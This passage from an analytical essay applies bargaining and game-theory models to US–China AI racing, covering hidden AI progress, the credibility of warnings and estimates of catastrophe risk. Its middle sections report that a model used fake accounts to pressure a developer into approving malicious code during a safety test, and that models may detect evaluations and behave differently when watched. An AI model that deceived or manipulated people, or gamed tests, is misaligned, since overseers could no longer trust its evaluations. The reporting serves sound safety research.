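Concern for reputation can make matters worse. Fearon notes that some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam as attempts to look resolute to other countries, and that small nations sometimes fight hopeless wars to show they are hard to subdue. A government might similarly refuse limits on AI if it feared that accepting them would invite demands over trade or territory. However, Fearon allows that reputation can also support honesty when states deal with each other often enough over similar enough questions. The United States and China deal with each other constantly, but they have little shared history of bargaining over AI.

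### What rivals can hide in AI development

A large data centre is hard to conceal because it takes up land, draws a great deal of power, and satellites can photograph it. A rival can therefore roughly estimate how much computing power a country has, but it cannot tell from photographs how efficient the country's algorithms are, how capable its unreleased models are, or how much of the research its AI systems now do.

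A country has reasons to misrepresent these things in both directions. If it exaggerates its progress, its rival may settle for less or give up hope of winning. If it conceals its progress, its rival can't copy it and has less reason to respond with sabotage or tighter export controls. A country that says little about its programme may therefore be behind or protecting a lead. A strong B in the example above is like a country with an advance that its rival has not seen. The rival might offer terms suited to a country that is falling behind, and a race would follow when the country with the hidden advance refused them.

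One recent investigation gives an idea of how much outsiders miss. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave the independent AI evaluator METR access to internal data so that it could judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of what it saw, which included test scores for internal models, training figures, forecasts and staff interviews. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research.

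A difference of that size would change any estimate of who will win. Suppose a leading developer is six months ahead of a rival that keeps working at the old pace. After another year, the lead would be about 10 months if the leader works 1.3 times as fast as before, 18 months if twice as fast, and 30 months if three times as fast. A rival that noticed no acceleration would expect the lead to stay at six months.

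The public evidence made that mistake easy. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had hardly changed. The results for unreleased models rule this out. Even METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, and the well-known forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These observers revised their estimates when they learned what Anthropic knew, which is how private information should work in Fearon's account. They had no stake in a contest with Anthropic, so national pride does not explain their error.

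According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, but it found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz adds that the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help an outsider judge whether the acceleration will continue.

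Anthropic faces the problem Japan faced in 1904. It could make its claim easy to check only by releasing evidence that would help its competitors. It withheld that evidence to protect research, and nothing in METR's account suggests a bluff, but the result for a rival government is much the same as if it were bluffing. Chinese officials can read that AI research at one American company has doubled its pace, and they must decide how far to trust an assessment whose best evidence they can't see.

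A friendly legislature has run into the same obstacle. In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential.

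The exchange also shows a gap in the two-state model, which assumes that a government knows its own side's secrets. In AI, companies hold many of them. Mowshowitz urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted report, presumably because lawmakers don't have it. If the White House negotiated limits on AI with Beijing, its officials might know less about the speed of American research than a few hundred employees in San Francisco do. The officials could then misjudge their own country's chances, and no exchange of information between the two governments would correct the mistake.

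### What neither side knows

Some facts that matter to a deal are unknown to everyone, so a rival couldn't learn them by spying. For example, developers test an AI model by putting it in a tempting situation and watching what it does. If the model detects the test, it may behave better than it would elsewhere, so the developer can't be sure how it will act in real use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, states in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. It cites recent incidents, including one during its own testing, and reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and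 that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

Anthropic has tried to measure the problem by examining signals inside its models while they take tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests, the signals linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness changed those choices, and a model that notices a test might behave better, worse or much the same.

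Shared ignorance need not prevent a deal. When neither A nor B knew whether B was strong, both used the same average and a bargaining range remained. Similarly, if two governments both saw a one in ten chance of losing control of a hastily built system, that shared fear would leave them more room for a deal.

People can weigh the same uncertain evidence differently. During a test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that no other model in the tests behaved as aggressively, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. If training is the reason, the danger is falling. If the newer models recognised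 the test, the results are weak evidence of how they will behave outside it.

A milder case appears in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on a private version of the company's August report and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an assessment it published the same day, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain how to put it together. METR and Anthropic share data and want to cooperate. Even if Washington and Beijing shared everything they know about AI, they could presumably still disagree about how dangerous it is.

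### Why warnings about danger are hard to believe

Warnings about AI create a new form of the bluffing problem. A state that wants its rival to slow down benefits from saying AI is dangerous, whether or not it believes it. The rival knows this, so it discounts even sincere warnings.

Suppose A thinks there is a 0.3 chance that B has found strong evidence of danger. A warning from B should raise that estimate to 1 if B would warn only when it had such evidence, and leave it at 0.3 if B would warn in any case. Now suppose B would always warn if it had evidence and would warn half the time if it had none. A would then hear a sincere warning with probability 0.3 and an empty one with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The chance that a warning is sincere is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46, so even after a sincere warning A would think that B probably had no evidence.

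A rival's warning about danger can be hard to trust, even though both sides would suffer if a system escaped control. If B has seen real evidence, it certainly wants A to believe the warning. But B may want this just as much if it has seen nothing, because it benefits from a slower rival either way. The common interest in survival makes sincere warnings more likely but no easier to distinguish from insincere ones. Fearon does mention research in which talk affects bargaining even when it carries no penalty for the speaker, for instance by showing that a party is serious about negotiating.

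An offer to give something up is more informative than a warning alone. Suppose A has a 0.8 chance of winning a race and thinks racing would cost it 0.1, so it expects 0.7. A would lose by settling for 0.6 unless it privately thought racing would cost it at least 0.2, so offering to do so would support its warning of danger. The trailing side, B, expects only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from the race. It would welcome a pause that gave it half the prize even if it thought AI perfectly safe, so its warning is weak evidence of danger. But A's offer is ambiguous too, because A would also settle for 0.6 if it had privately lowered its chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.7. B might conclude that A's lead was smaller than it looked and hold out for more.

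The form of the proposal matters for the same reason. A freeze that leaves everyone where they are protects the leader, while a pause that binds only the most advanced developers lets the others catch up. Each side has reason to distrust a rival's warning when it comes with a plan that would seem to favor that rival. A state could make its warning more credible by slowing its own work first, because that would be a sacrifice if it thought the danger was imaginary. Admissions are also easier to believe than accusations. AISI, for example, had nothing obvious to gain by reporting that something went wrong in its own tests.

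Officials have discounted sincere warnings in other fields, as Jagow did in 1914. For AI, the correspondence between Anthropic and the Commons committee offers a small clue. White noted that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for developers to slow their pace, and explained why the company would not release the evidence. Byrne replied that this reasoning added to concerns that leading AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Byrne gave more weight to what the company withheld than to its stated concern. But Byrne was objecting to the refusal, not disputing that the danger was real, and a committee chair questioning a company is in a different position from a government judging a rival.

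The reaction to METR's assessment supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz observes that it led many people to expect faster progress, and wonders why they had not believed Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already been describing much the same thing. One likely reason is that AI companies have more to gain than METR from dramatic claims about the companies' technology. METR also supplied a number, which may have persuaded some readers by itself. But the audience was mostly people who follow AI closely, and they may be more open to such evidence than a security official would be.

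If officials do reason this way, the exchange between Trump and Xi in September 2026 would be hard for either side to interpret. Xi's insistence on human control might reflect real worry, but it would also suit a country that wanted the United States to slow down. An American official who thought the United States was ahead would have an obvious reason to suspect the second motive. That suspicion could be reasonable even if it were wrong, since a leader who was not worried might have said the same thing.

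## How confidence in controlling AI changes the bargain

An American official might think Xi's worry about AI was sincere but mistaken. Two governments can agree about who is ahead and disagree about whether a system built in a hurry would stay under human control. A government with confidence in control believes that it would, and so thinks catastrophe is unlikely. This confidence can make negotiated restraint fail, as confidence in winning can, but it works differently.

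If the United States and China each put their own chance of winning at 70%, at least one is wrong, because only one can win. But both may be right if each puts the chance of losing control of AI at 2%. Rendall and colleagues similarly treat being overtaken by a rival and provoking a war as dangers familiar from earlier arms races, and losing control of AI as a new one that threatens everyone at once.

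When mutual optimism about winning leads two governments to race, an outsider who knows nothing about AI can tell that at least one of them has misjudged the odds. Judging a race that results from shared confidence in control requires knowing how dangerous the technology is, because both governments could be right. If the danger is as small as they believe, the race may do little harm, and a pause would mostly delay useful inventions.

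Disagreements about control tend to concern the future more than the present. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the public arguments of AI optimists and pessimists into premises. It finds that both camps regard human extinction as unacceptable and mostly agree on current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, argues that improving AI makes it safer and easier to control. Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, argues that a system able to modify itself could escape any guarantee about its behaviour. Their dispute is about future systems, so inspecting today's models cannot settle it.

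### Adding catastrophe to the bargaining model

A side that is confident it can control AI expects less harm from racing, and this affects how it bargains. A small, unpublished extension of Fearon's model, using invented numbers, illustrates how much this matters.

Suppose a race ends in catastrophe with probability q. Catastrophe inflicts a loss D on each side and leaves nobody with the prize. Otherwise A wins a prize worth 1 with probability p. Racing has no other costs, and an agreement that both sides keep removes the risk of catastrophe altogether. On average, racing is then worth

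(1 − q)p − qD

to A, which will demand at least that much of the prize in a deal. B works out its own minimum in the same way, using its own estimates. As before, a deal is possible when the two minimums add up to less than 1.

Let D = 1, so that catastrophe is as far below losing the race as winning is above it. Suppose each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and the risk of catastrophe at 0.05. Each then demands at least 0.95 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.615. The demands add up to 1.23, so no deal is possible. If both put the risk at 0.12, each demands only 0.496, so an even split is barely acceptable to both.

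As with a costlier war, a deal becomes possible even though both sides are as confident of winning as before. Rewriting A's minimum as p − q(p + D) shows why. In a catastrophe, A loses D and the share of the prize it had hoped to win, so its expected loss from catastrophe is q(p + D). This loss replaces a, the cost of fighting in the original model.

If both sides still put their chance of winning at 0.7, the probability of catastrophe at which a deal becomes possible depends heavily on the catastrophe's severity, D.

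| Loss from catastrophe, D | Lowest shared estimate of risk that allows a deal |
|---|---|
| 0 (no worse than losing the race) | 29% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 9 | 2% |
| 99 | 0.2% |

Two governments could agree that the chance of losing control of AI is 5% and still disagree about whether to race, because one thinks a loss of control would be an expensive accident and the other thinks its country would not survive.

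Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, find a related trade-off between the two kinds of confidence. In their model, a state gains by secretly breaking an agreement on AI if the product of three numbers is above 1: the value of winning relative to the value of the agreement, the chance that a race avoids catastrophe, and the state's chance of winning if it cheats first.

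Suppose a state values winning at 1.5 times the agreement and thinks cheating would give it an 80% chance of winning. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 times the agreement, so it cheats. At a risk of 20%, cheating is worth only 0.96 times the agreement, so it keeps the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a trailing country could offer concessions to make an agreement more attractive to the leader. In the first case, concessions that raised the agreement's value to the leader by a little over 8% would be enough. The model treats losing the race as no better than catastrophe, as in the first row of the table. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI.

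So far we have assumed that restraint doesn't lower either side's payoff. If it does, as in Slantchev's version of the model, confidence in control can remove the bargaining range even when the two sides agree on who is likely to win. Suppose both sides think they are equally likely to win, and restraint would lower each side's payoff by 0.06. If both put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, each expects 0.47 from racing and 0.44 from an even split with restraint, so they race. If both put the risk at 5%, each expects 0.425 from racing, so they prefer the even split.

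### When only one side is afraid

Now suppose that A puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.02 and B puts it at 0.3, while both still put their own chance of winning at 0.7 and D is 1. A demands at least 0.67 of the prize, but B will accept as little as 0.19. A deal is possible despite their disagreement, but B gets only 0.19 to 0.33 of the prize. B accepts this small share, even though it thinks it would probably win the race, because it fears that winning would lead to catastrophe.

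B therefore has a reason to hide its fear. It wants A to believe that AI is dangerous, but it does not want A to know how much B would give up to avoid the danger. A government in this position might warn about AI in general while insisting that its own programme is safe. The bluff could backfire if A came to think that B also put the risk at 0.02, because A would then expect B to demand 0.67 as well and might conclude that talks were pointless.

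If the two sides compare their evidence and both adopt the average estimate, 0.16, each demands at least 0.43, so a deal could give either side between 0.43 and 0.57. Agreeing about the risk gives B much better terms, but it does not make a deal any more possible, because the range is still 0.14 wide.

With these numbers, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of risk add up to more than about 0.24. Estimates of 0.02 and 0.3 meet this condition, as does a shared estimate of 0.16. Estimates of 0.02 and 0.08 do not, and if both sides adopted 0.05 instead, their sum would still be too low. At least one side would have to become more worried without the other becoming less worried by as much.

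### When the rivals have nothing to trade

A worried country can compensate a confident one only if they have something to exchange and each trusts the other to deliver it. Otherwise, each government faces a simpler choice between holding back and speeding up. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) analyse this choice in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND.

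In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets payoff A and the other gets payoff B. If both countries follow the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which covers dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war.

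If a country expects its rival to hold back, accelerating raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its average payoff but also subtracts c, so accelerating is better only if c is smaller than the gain. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The table shows a country's average payoff when it thinks c is 1 and when it thinks c is 4.

| | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 4 |
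|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, its rival holds back | 7 | 4 |
| It holds back, its rival accelerates | 3 | 0 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 2 |

If both countries think c is 1, each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because they get 5 each but would get 6 each if both held back. If both think c is 4, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, an outcome that neither country can improve on by changing its own choice alone. But a race is also an equilibrium, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 2 by accelerating and 0 by holding back.

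Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks, and they leave differing perceptions to future work. Their payoffs still imply that one confident country can be enough to cause a race. Suppose one country thinks c is 1 and the other thinks it is 4, and each knows what the other thinks. The first accelerates whatever the second does. The second would hold back if the first did, but it knows the first will accelerate, so it accelerates too, and they race just as they would if neither were worried.

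In the bargaining model, the worried country could get its rival to hold back by accepting a smaller share. Here it has nothing to offer, so agreement about the risk matters more. If the two countries settled on the average of their estimates, 2.5, which is above the threshold of 2, mutual restraint would become possible. But if the worried country had started at 2.5 instead of 4, the average would be 1.75, below the threshold, and both would race despite agreeing about the danger.

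Even above the threshold, holding back is worthwhile with these payoffs only if the chance that the rival also holds back is greater than 2/c. That minimum falls from 80% at c = 2.5 to 50% at c = 4 and 20% at c = 10, so a country needs less trust in its rival when it thinks a race is more dangerous. But a country cannot be confident that its rival will hold back if it suspects that the rival thinks AI is safe. A shared estimate therefore helps most when each side knows that the other holds it.

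Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which countries earn some return from AI until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and each country commits to one strategy until it does. If both think c is 4, restraint holds only if accelerating would bring less than about 0.22 extra per round. If the chance of AGI is 50%, restraint holds even if accelerating would bring almost 2 extra per round. Ordinary commercial gains can therefore outweigh a serious fear of catastrophe when AGI seems far off. That fear matters more when AGI seems closer, but so does the temptation to be first if the countries think AI is safe.

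Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a broadly similar result from a different starting point. In Root's basic model, the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding risks to the model that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI, can create conditions for cooperation.

A simpler model, from the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, expresses the threshold as a probability. It assumes that a country is sure to win if it builds superintelligence while its rival pauses. If winning is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −9, building alone stops being attractive once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If catastrophe is worth −99, the threshold is 1%. A country's confidence that it would win a race does not affect the threshold, but only because the model assumes that the rival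 never responds when the country breaks a mutual pause.

One commenter on the post objected that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. Such a leader would value winning more highly, so the risk of catastrophe would have to be greater to make a pause attractive. If winning were as good as catastrophe was bad, the leader would prefer a pause only if that risk were above 50%.

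### When fear is enough to stop one country alone

In the RAND model, a country never holds back while its rival accelerates, however high it estimates the danger, because the rival has already exposed both of them to the full risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the danger depends instead on how carefully the winner has behaved. A country that pauses to work on safety can still develop superintelligence first, and will then do so safely. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Pausing therefore preserves some chance of a safe outcome even when the rival races.

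In this model, a country values its own safe win at 1, the other country's safe win at 1 − W, and a catastrophe at −C. W measures the winner's advantage, so if W = 1, losing is worth nothing. The safety level, s, is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. σ (sigma) measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A higher σ makes the outcome less predictable, so the speed gained by racing matters less.

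Two equally capable countries, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each have an even chance of winning if both pause, so each expects 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to about 82%, and it expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This falls below 0.5 when C exceeds about 1.6, so above that value each country does best to pause if the other pauses.

If its rival races, a country that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning, so it will pause only if C is at least about 8.9. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each country does best by copying the other.

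Roussel and colleagues distinguish four situations by which outcomes are stable. The values of C below come from their formulas, using the same W, s and σ.

| Situation | Stable outcome | Cost of catastrophe, C |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6, if equally capable |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9, if equally capable |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9, if equally capable |
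| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | 1.4 to 3.6, if the leader would win 88% of the time when both follow the same policy |

Subversion arises because the leader can pause and still expect a good chance of winning, whereas the laggard's best hope is to take less care over safety while the leader is careful. So two countries with the same view of the danger may still behave differently.

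The thresholds are sensitive to the other assumptions. If the winner's advantage W falls from 1 to 0.7, equally capable countries will answer a pause with a pause once C reaches 0.8. Raising σ to 0.2 has almost the same effect. A government that is less sure it knows how to build superintelligence therefore has more reason to pause, even if its view of the danger stays the same.

The model treats C as an objective fact, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about it to future work. Their thresholds suggest that two equally capable rivals will both race, as in the RAND model, if one puts C at 1 and the other at 3. If the second instead puts C at 10, it pauses while the more confident first country races. If these two then agree on the average, 5.5, both may pause, but both may also race, because the second country will no longer pause without its rival.

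A government confident that it can control AI may agree that a catastrophe would be terrible but doubt that one is likely. Suppose racing still gives a country an 82% chance of beating a rival that pauses, but the country puts the risk from racing at 5% instead of 15%. It will then match the rival's pause only if C is at least 6.8. If it puts the risk at 2%, C must be at least about 18. This calculation changes only the danger of racing, whereas in the original model one parameter determines both the danger and the speed gained. The 15% figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, so a government that distrusts those surveys could accept the rest of the model and still decide to race.

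### Whose AI looks dangerous

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) presents a model in which even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe does nothing to discourage racing. Two countries are already close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays for the system and gets the whole prize if the AI proves safe, while the other gets nothing. If the AI proves unsafe, both suffer the same loss.

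Suppose the prize is worth 3, deploying reduces a country's payoff by 1, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe reduces each country's payoff by 10. The country that deploys expects 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −0.6. The country that waits expects −2, because it bears the same risk with no chance of the prize. Each therefore prefers to deploy first, even though deploying does more harm than good on average. If a catastrophe reduces each country's payoff by 100 instead, the expected payoffs fall to −18.6 and −20, but deploying is still better by 1.4.

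The result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if the first country does not. The same thing happens in the RAND model once the rival has decided to accelerate, since a country then gains 2 by following whether c is 1 or 4. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, while his model starts with the race under way. His model shows that fear cannot restrain a country that no longer expects its rival to hold back, but because mutual restraint is not among the choices, it does not show that fear would be useless in negotiations.

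One of Tan's remedies again allows the prize to be divided. If the winner must share it, a country gains less by deploying first. With a loss of 10 from a catastrophe and the other numbers as before, giving the second country 40% of the prize would ensure that neither country deployed when it expected deployment to do more harm than good.

More competitors can make the problem worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once a market contains enough firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A deal between two governments would therefore have to restrain the companies in each country as well.

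Tan also considers countries that each believe their own AI would be safer than their rival's. Such a country has more reason to deploy first if it thinks a catastrophe would be worse, because going first prevents the rival from deploying a system it considers more dangerous. Suppose the country thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 75%. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10, deploying first brings an extra benefit of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If the loss would be 100, the extra benefit is 5.

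A country's belief that its own AI is safer than its rival's resembles confidence in winning more than ordinary confidence in control. Two rivals cannot both be right about this, though both could be right that AI is safe. Agreement about relative safety would help even if their estimate of the danger stayed the same, since neither would then see a safety reason to be first.

Distrust of a rival's engineering can encourage a country to negotiate when it thinks a deal is available, and to race when it does not. In the bargaining model with D = 1, suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7 and the risk of catastrophe if it wins at 2%. If A thinks B's AI would be equally safe, it demands 0.67 of the prize. If it thinks there is a 30% chance of catastrophe should B win, it demands only 0.58, because a deal would protect it from B's AI.

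Optimism about safety research can also favour restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms risk disaster whenever the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. When this risk is low, racing is stable but keeping pace with safety research is not. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may do either, and at high levels racing is no longer stable.

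Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI development, keeping pace with it becomes stable once disaster strikes at a rate of at least 0.5, and racing stops being stable above a rate of 1. If safety research moves at 80% of that speed, these thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

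A government may therefore be optimistic about safety in two ways with opposite effects. It has less reason to slow down if it thinks AI built in a hurry will probably be safe, but more reason if it thinks a little more time would make AI much safer. Fudenberg and Koh modeled profit-making firms but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### When agreement is enough

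In the bargaining model, agreeing on the average risk left the range of possible deals equally wide only because both sides gave themselves the same chance of winning and thought catastrophe would be equally bad. Suppose instead that A puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and B puts its own at 0.4, with D = 1. A thinks the risk of catastrophe is 0.02, and B thinks it is 0.18. A then demands at least 0.862 and B at least 0.148. These add up to 1.01, which is more than the whole prize, so there is no deal. If both adopt the average risk of 0.10, A's demand falls to 0.71 and B's rises to 0.26. The total is now 0.97, so they can agree.

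Averaging the two sides' estimates of risk helps here because A expects to win the prize and so has more to lose from a catastrophe. As A becomes more afraid and B less afraid, A's demand falls by more than B's rises. If A had started out more afraid than B, the same averaging would have narrowed the bargaining range. Agreement on risk is therefore most useful when the side that is confident of winning is also confident of control. A country with a clear technical lead might well hold both beliefs, since its success gives it reasons to trust its engineers and to expect to win.

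Where the rivals cannot trade, agreeing on the risk helps if it raises the confident side's estimate above the threshold for restraint without lowering the worried side's estimate below it. Restraint then becomes possible, though each side must still expect the other to hold back and keep its word. If the average of the two estimates is below the threshold, the worried side has to persuade its rival, because meeting halfway would leave both sides below it.

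When both sides already think the danger is small, sharing estimates will not help, and only evidence that raises those estimates can produce restraint. Suppose both put their chance of winning at 0.7 and the risk of catastrophe at 0.02, but the true risk is 0.16. Each demands 0.67 of the prize, so they race. With D = 1, the race is actually worth 0.84 − 0.32 = 0.52 to the two together, while a deal would have been worth 1. They lose almost half the value of the prize because both underestimate the risk, and neither can learn of the danger by watching a rival that makes the same mistake.

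## Whether rational rivals can both stay confident

If two governments have different information, however, each may learn something from the other's decision to race. The strongest objection to Blainey's explanation of war is that a country should become less sure of winning when it finds its rival willing to fight, because the rival may know something it does not. If both sides reason this way, it is hard to see how both could stay confident until the fighting starts.

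In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay formalized this objection by proving that, under certain conditions, mutual optimism never leads rational states to war.

### A bet that nobody accepts

Fey and Ramsay introduce the idea with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. They then decide whether to bet on who has the higher number. If both agree, each pays a small fee, and the loser also pays the winner 1. In a tie, they pay only the fee.

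A 4 beats a random roll more often than it loses to one, so Alice and Bob might each want to bet with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob bets only with those numbers, Alice's 4 can at best tie, so she should not bet with it. Bob should not bet with a 4 for the same reason. Once both have ruled out 4s, a 5 can at best tie too, so they should rule that out as well. They would then bet only if both had a 6, but that would mean paying the fee for a certain tie, so they never bet, whatever they roll.

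The theorem carries this reasoning over to war under four conditions:

- The two sides have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information.
- Both know that fighting is wasteful, so a settlement leaves more to share.
- War needs the consent of both sides. Either can choose a settlement instead, on terms that do not depend on which of them asked for it.
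- When war is about to begin, that fact is common knowledge. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

The proof works by adding up what the two sides expect. Take all the situations in which both would choose to fight. Suppose that, on average across them, A wins with probability P and a settlement would give A a share R. B then wins with probability 1 − P and would get 1 − R from the settlement. Because both know that they are in one of these situations, each can use the averages to decide. With costs of a and b, A fights only if P − a is at least R, and B fights only if 1 − P − b is at least 1 − R. Adding the two conditions gives

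1 − a − b ≥ 1,

which is impossible if fighting costs anything. There can be no situation in which both choose to fight.

An example shows how confidence disappears. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows only its own strength. Evenly matched sides each have a 0.5 chance of winning, and a strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.9. Fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.05, and if they don't fight, they split the prize evenly.

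A strong side puts its chance of winning at 0.7, the average of 0.5 against a strong rival and 0.9 against a weak one. If both sides are strong, their estimates add up to 1.4, and each expects 0.65 from fighting after costs, compared with 0.5 from an even split. But a weak side would never agree to fight, so a rival that agrees must be strong. That lowers the chance of winning to 0.5 and the value of fighting to 0.45, so both sides choose the even split.

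Economists had already proved similar results about trade. Suppose someone offers to sell a share at a price that looks cheap. The seller may know something bad about the company, so a rational buyer should treat the offer as evidence of that. Fey and Ramsay cite "no trade" theorems from the 1970s and 1980s, which show that two people cannot have common knowledge that both expect to gain from trading a risky asset. One must lose what the other gains, so each should distrust the other's eagerness. War is worse than such a trade because it also destroys part of the prize.

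### How much reasoning the theorem needs

The theorem does not require leaders to be perfectly rational. Fey and Ramsay extend it to leaders who sometimes ignore bad news, or who fail to draw conclusions from the absence of a warning. The theorem can fail if leaders rule out the true state of affairs altogether, or if they lack a common prior.

People can also fail to ask what a rival's choice reveals. Serena (2019), in *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism*, examines players who make this mistake and compares them to people who overbid at auctions. When several bidders estimate the value of the same object, the winner is usually someone whose estimate was too high. A bidder who forgets this tends to pay too much. In the example above, two strong sides that did not ask why the other had agreed would each still expect 0.65, and they would fight.

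This offers a way to defend Blainey's theory, but also changes it. Private information alone would no longer explain the war. The leaders would also have to neglect the information in each other's behaviour, as many bidders seem to do in far simpler problems.

Even careful reasoners can go wrong if they misjudge each other. The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux has drawn attention to what each side knows about the other's knowledge. In the dice game, suppose Alice has a 6 and thinks Bob is naive enough to bet with any roll of 4 or more. She expects to win two times in three and tie otherwise, so she bets. If Bob also has a 6 and thinks the same of her, he bets too. They bet because each wrongly thinks the other cannot follow the argument.

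Something similar could happen with AI. American officials may not know whether Chinese leaders have learned how fast AI is speeding up research at American companies. If Chinese leaders know and still want to race, they may have an advantage that American intelligence has missed. If they do not know, their willingness to race is much weaker evidence of such an advantage.

### A peace that one side can impose

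The most important reply is Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011). They accept the mathematics but object to the condition that war needs both sides' consent, because it lets either side force a settlement on a rival that would rather fight.

Slantchev and Tarar give an example with no uncertainty. Each side has an even chance of winning the prize, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.25, so each expects 0.25 from fighting. The available settlement gives A 0.8 of the prize and B 0.2. B would do better to fight, and in the real world it could attack unless A offered more. In Fey and Ramsay's model, however, A chooses the settlement and B must accept it. Slantchev and Tarar remark that, by the same logic, Saddam Hussein could have defeated the 2003 invasion of Iraq by declining to fight it. There is no war in the example, but this has nothing to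 do with what either side believes about its chances.

In the usual bargaining models, a country can avoid war only by offering terms that its rival prefers to fighting. Optimism can then cause a war by making a country offer too little, as when A gambled on B's weakness in the earlier example. Slantchev and Tarar regard this gamble as one way mutual optimism leads to war. Another is trying to correct a rival's optimism by taking steps that might themselves start a fight.

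Fey and Ramsay anticipated part of this reply. Once B refuses A's demand, A learns that B is strong and would like to make a better offer. Fey and Ramsay argue that if the countries had a hotline, one of them would call with a proposal that the other would accept. War occurs in the bargaining model only because the rules do not allow another offer after the refusal.

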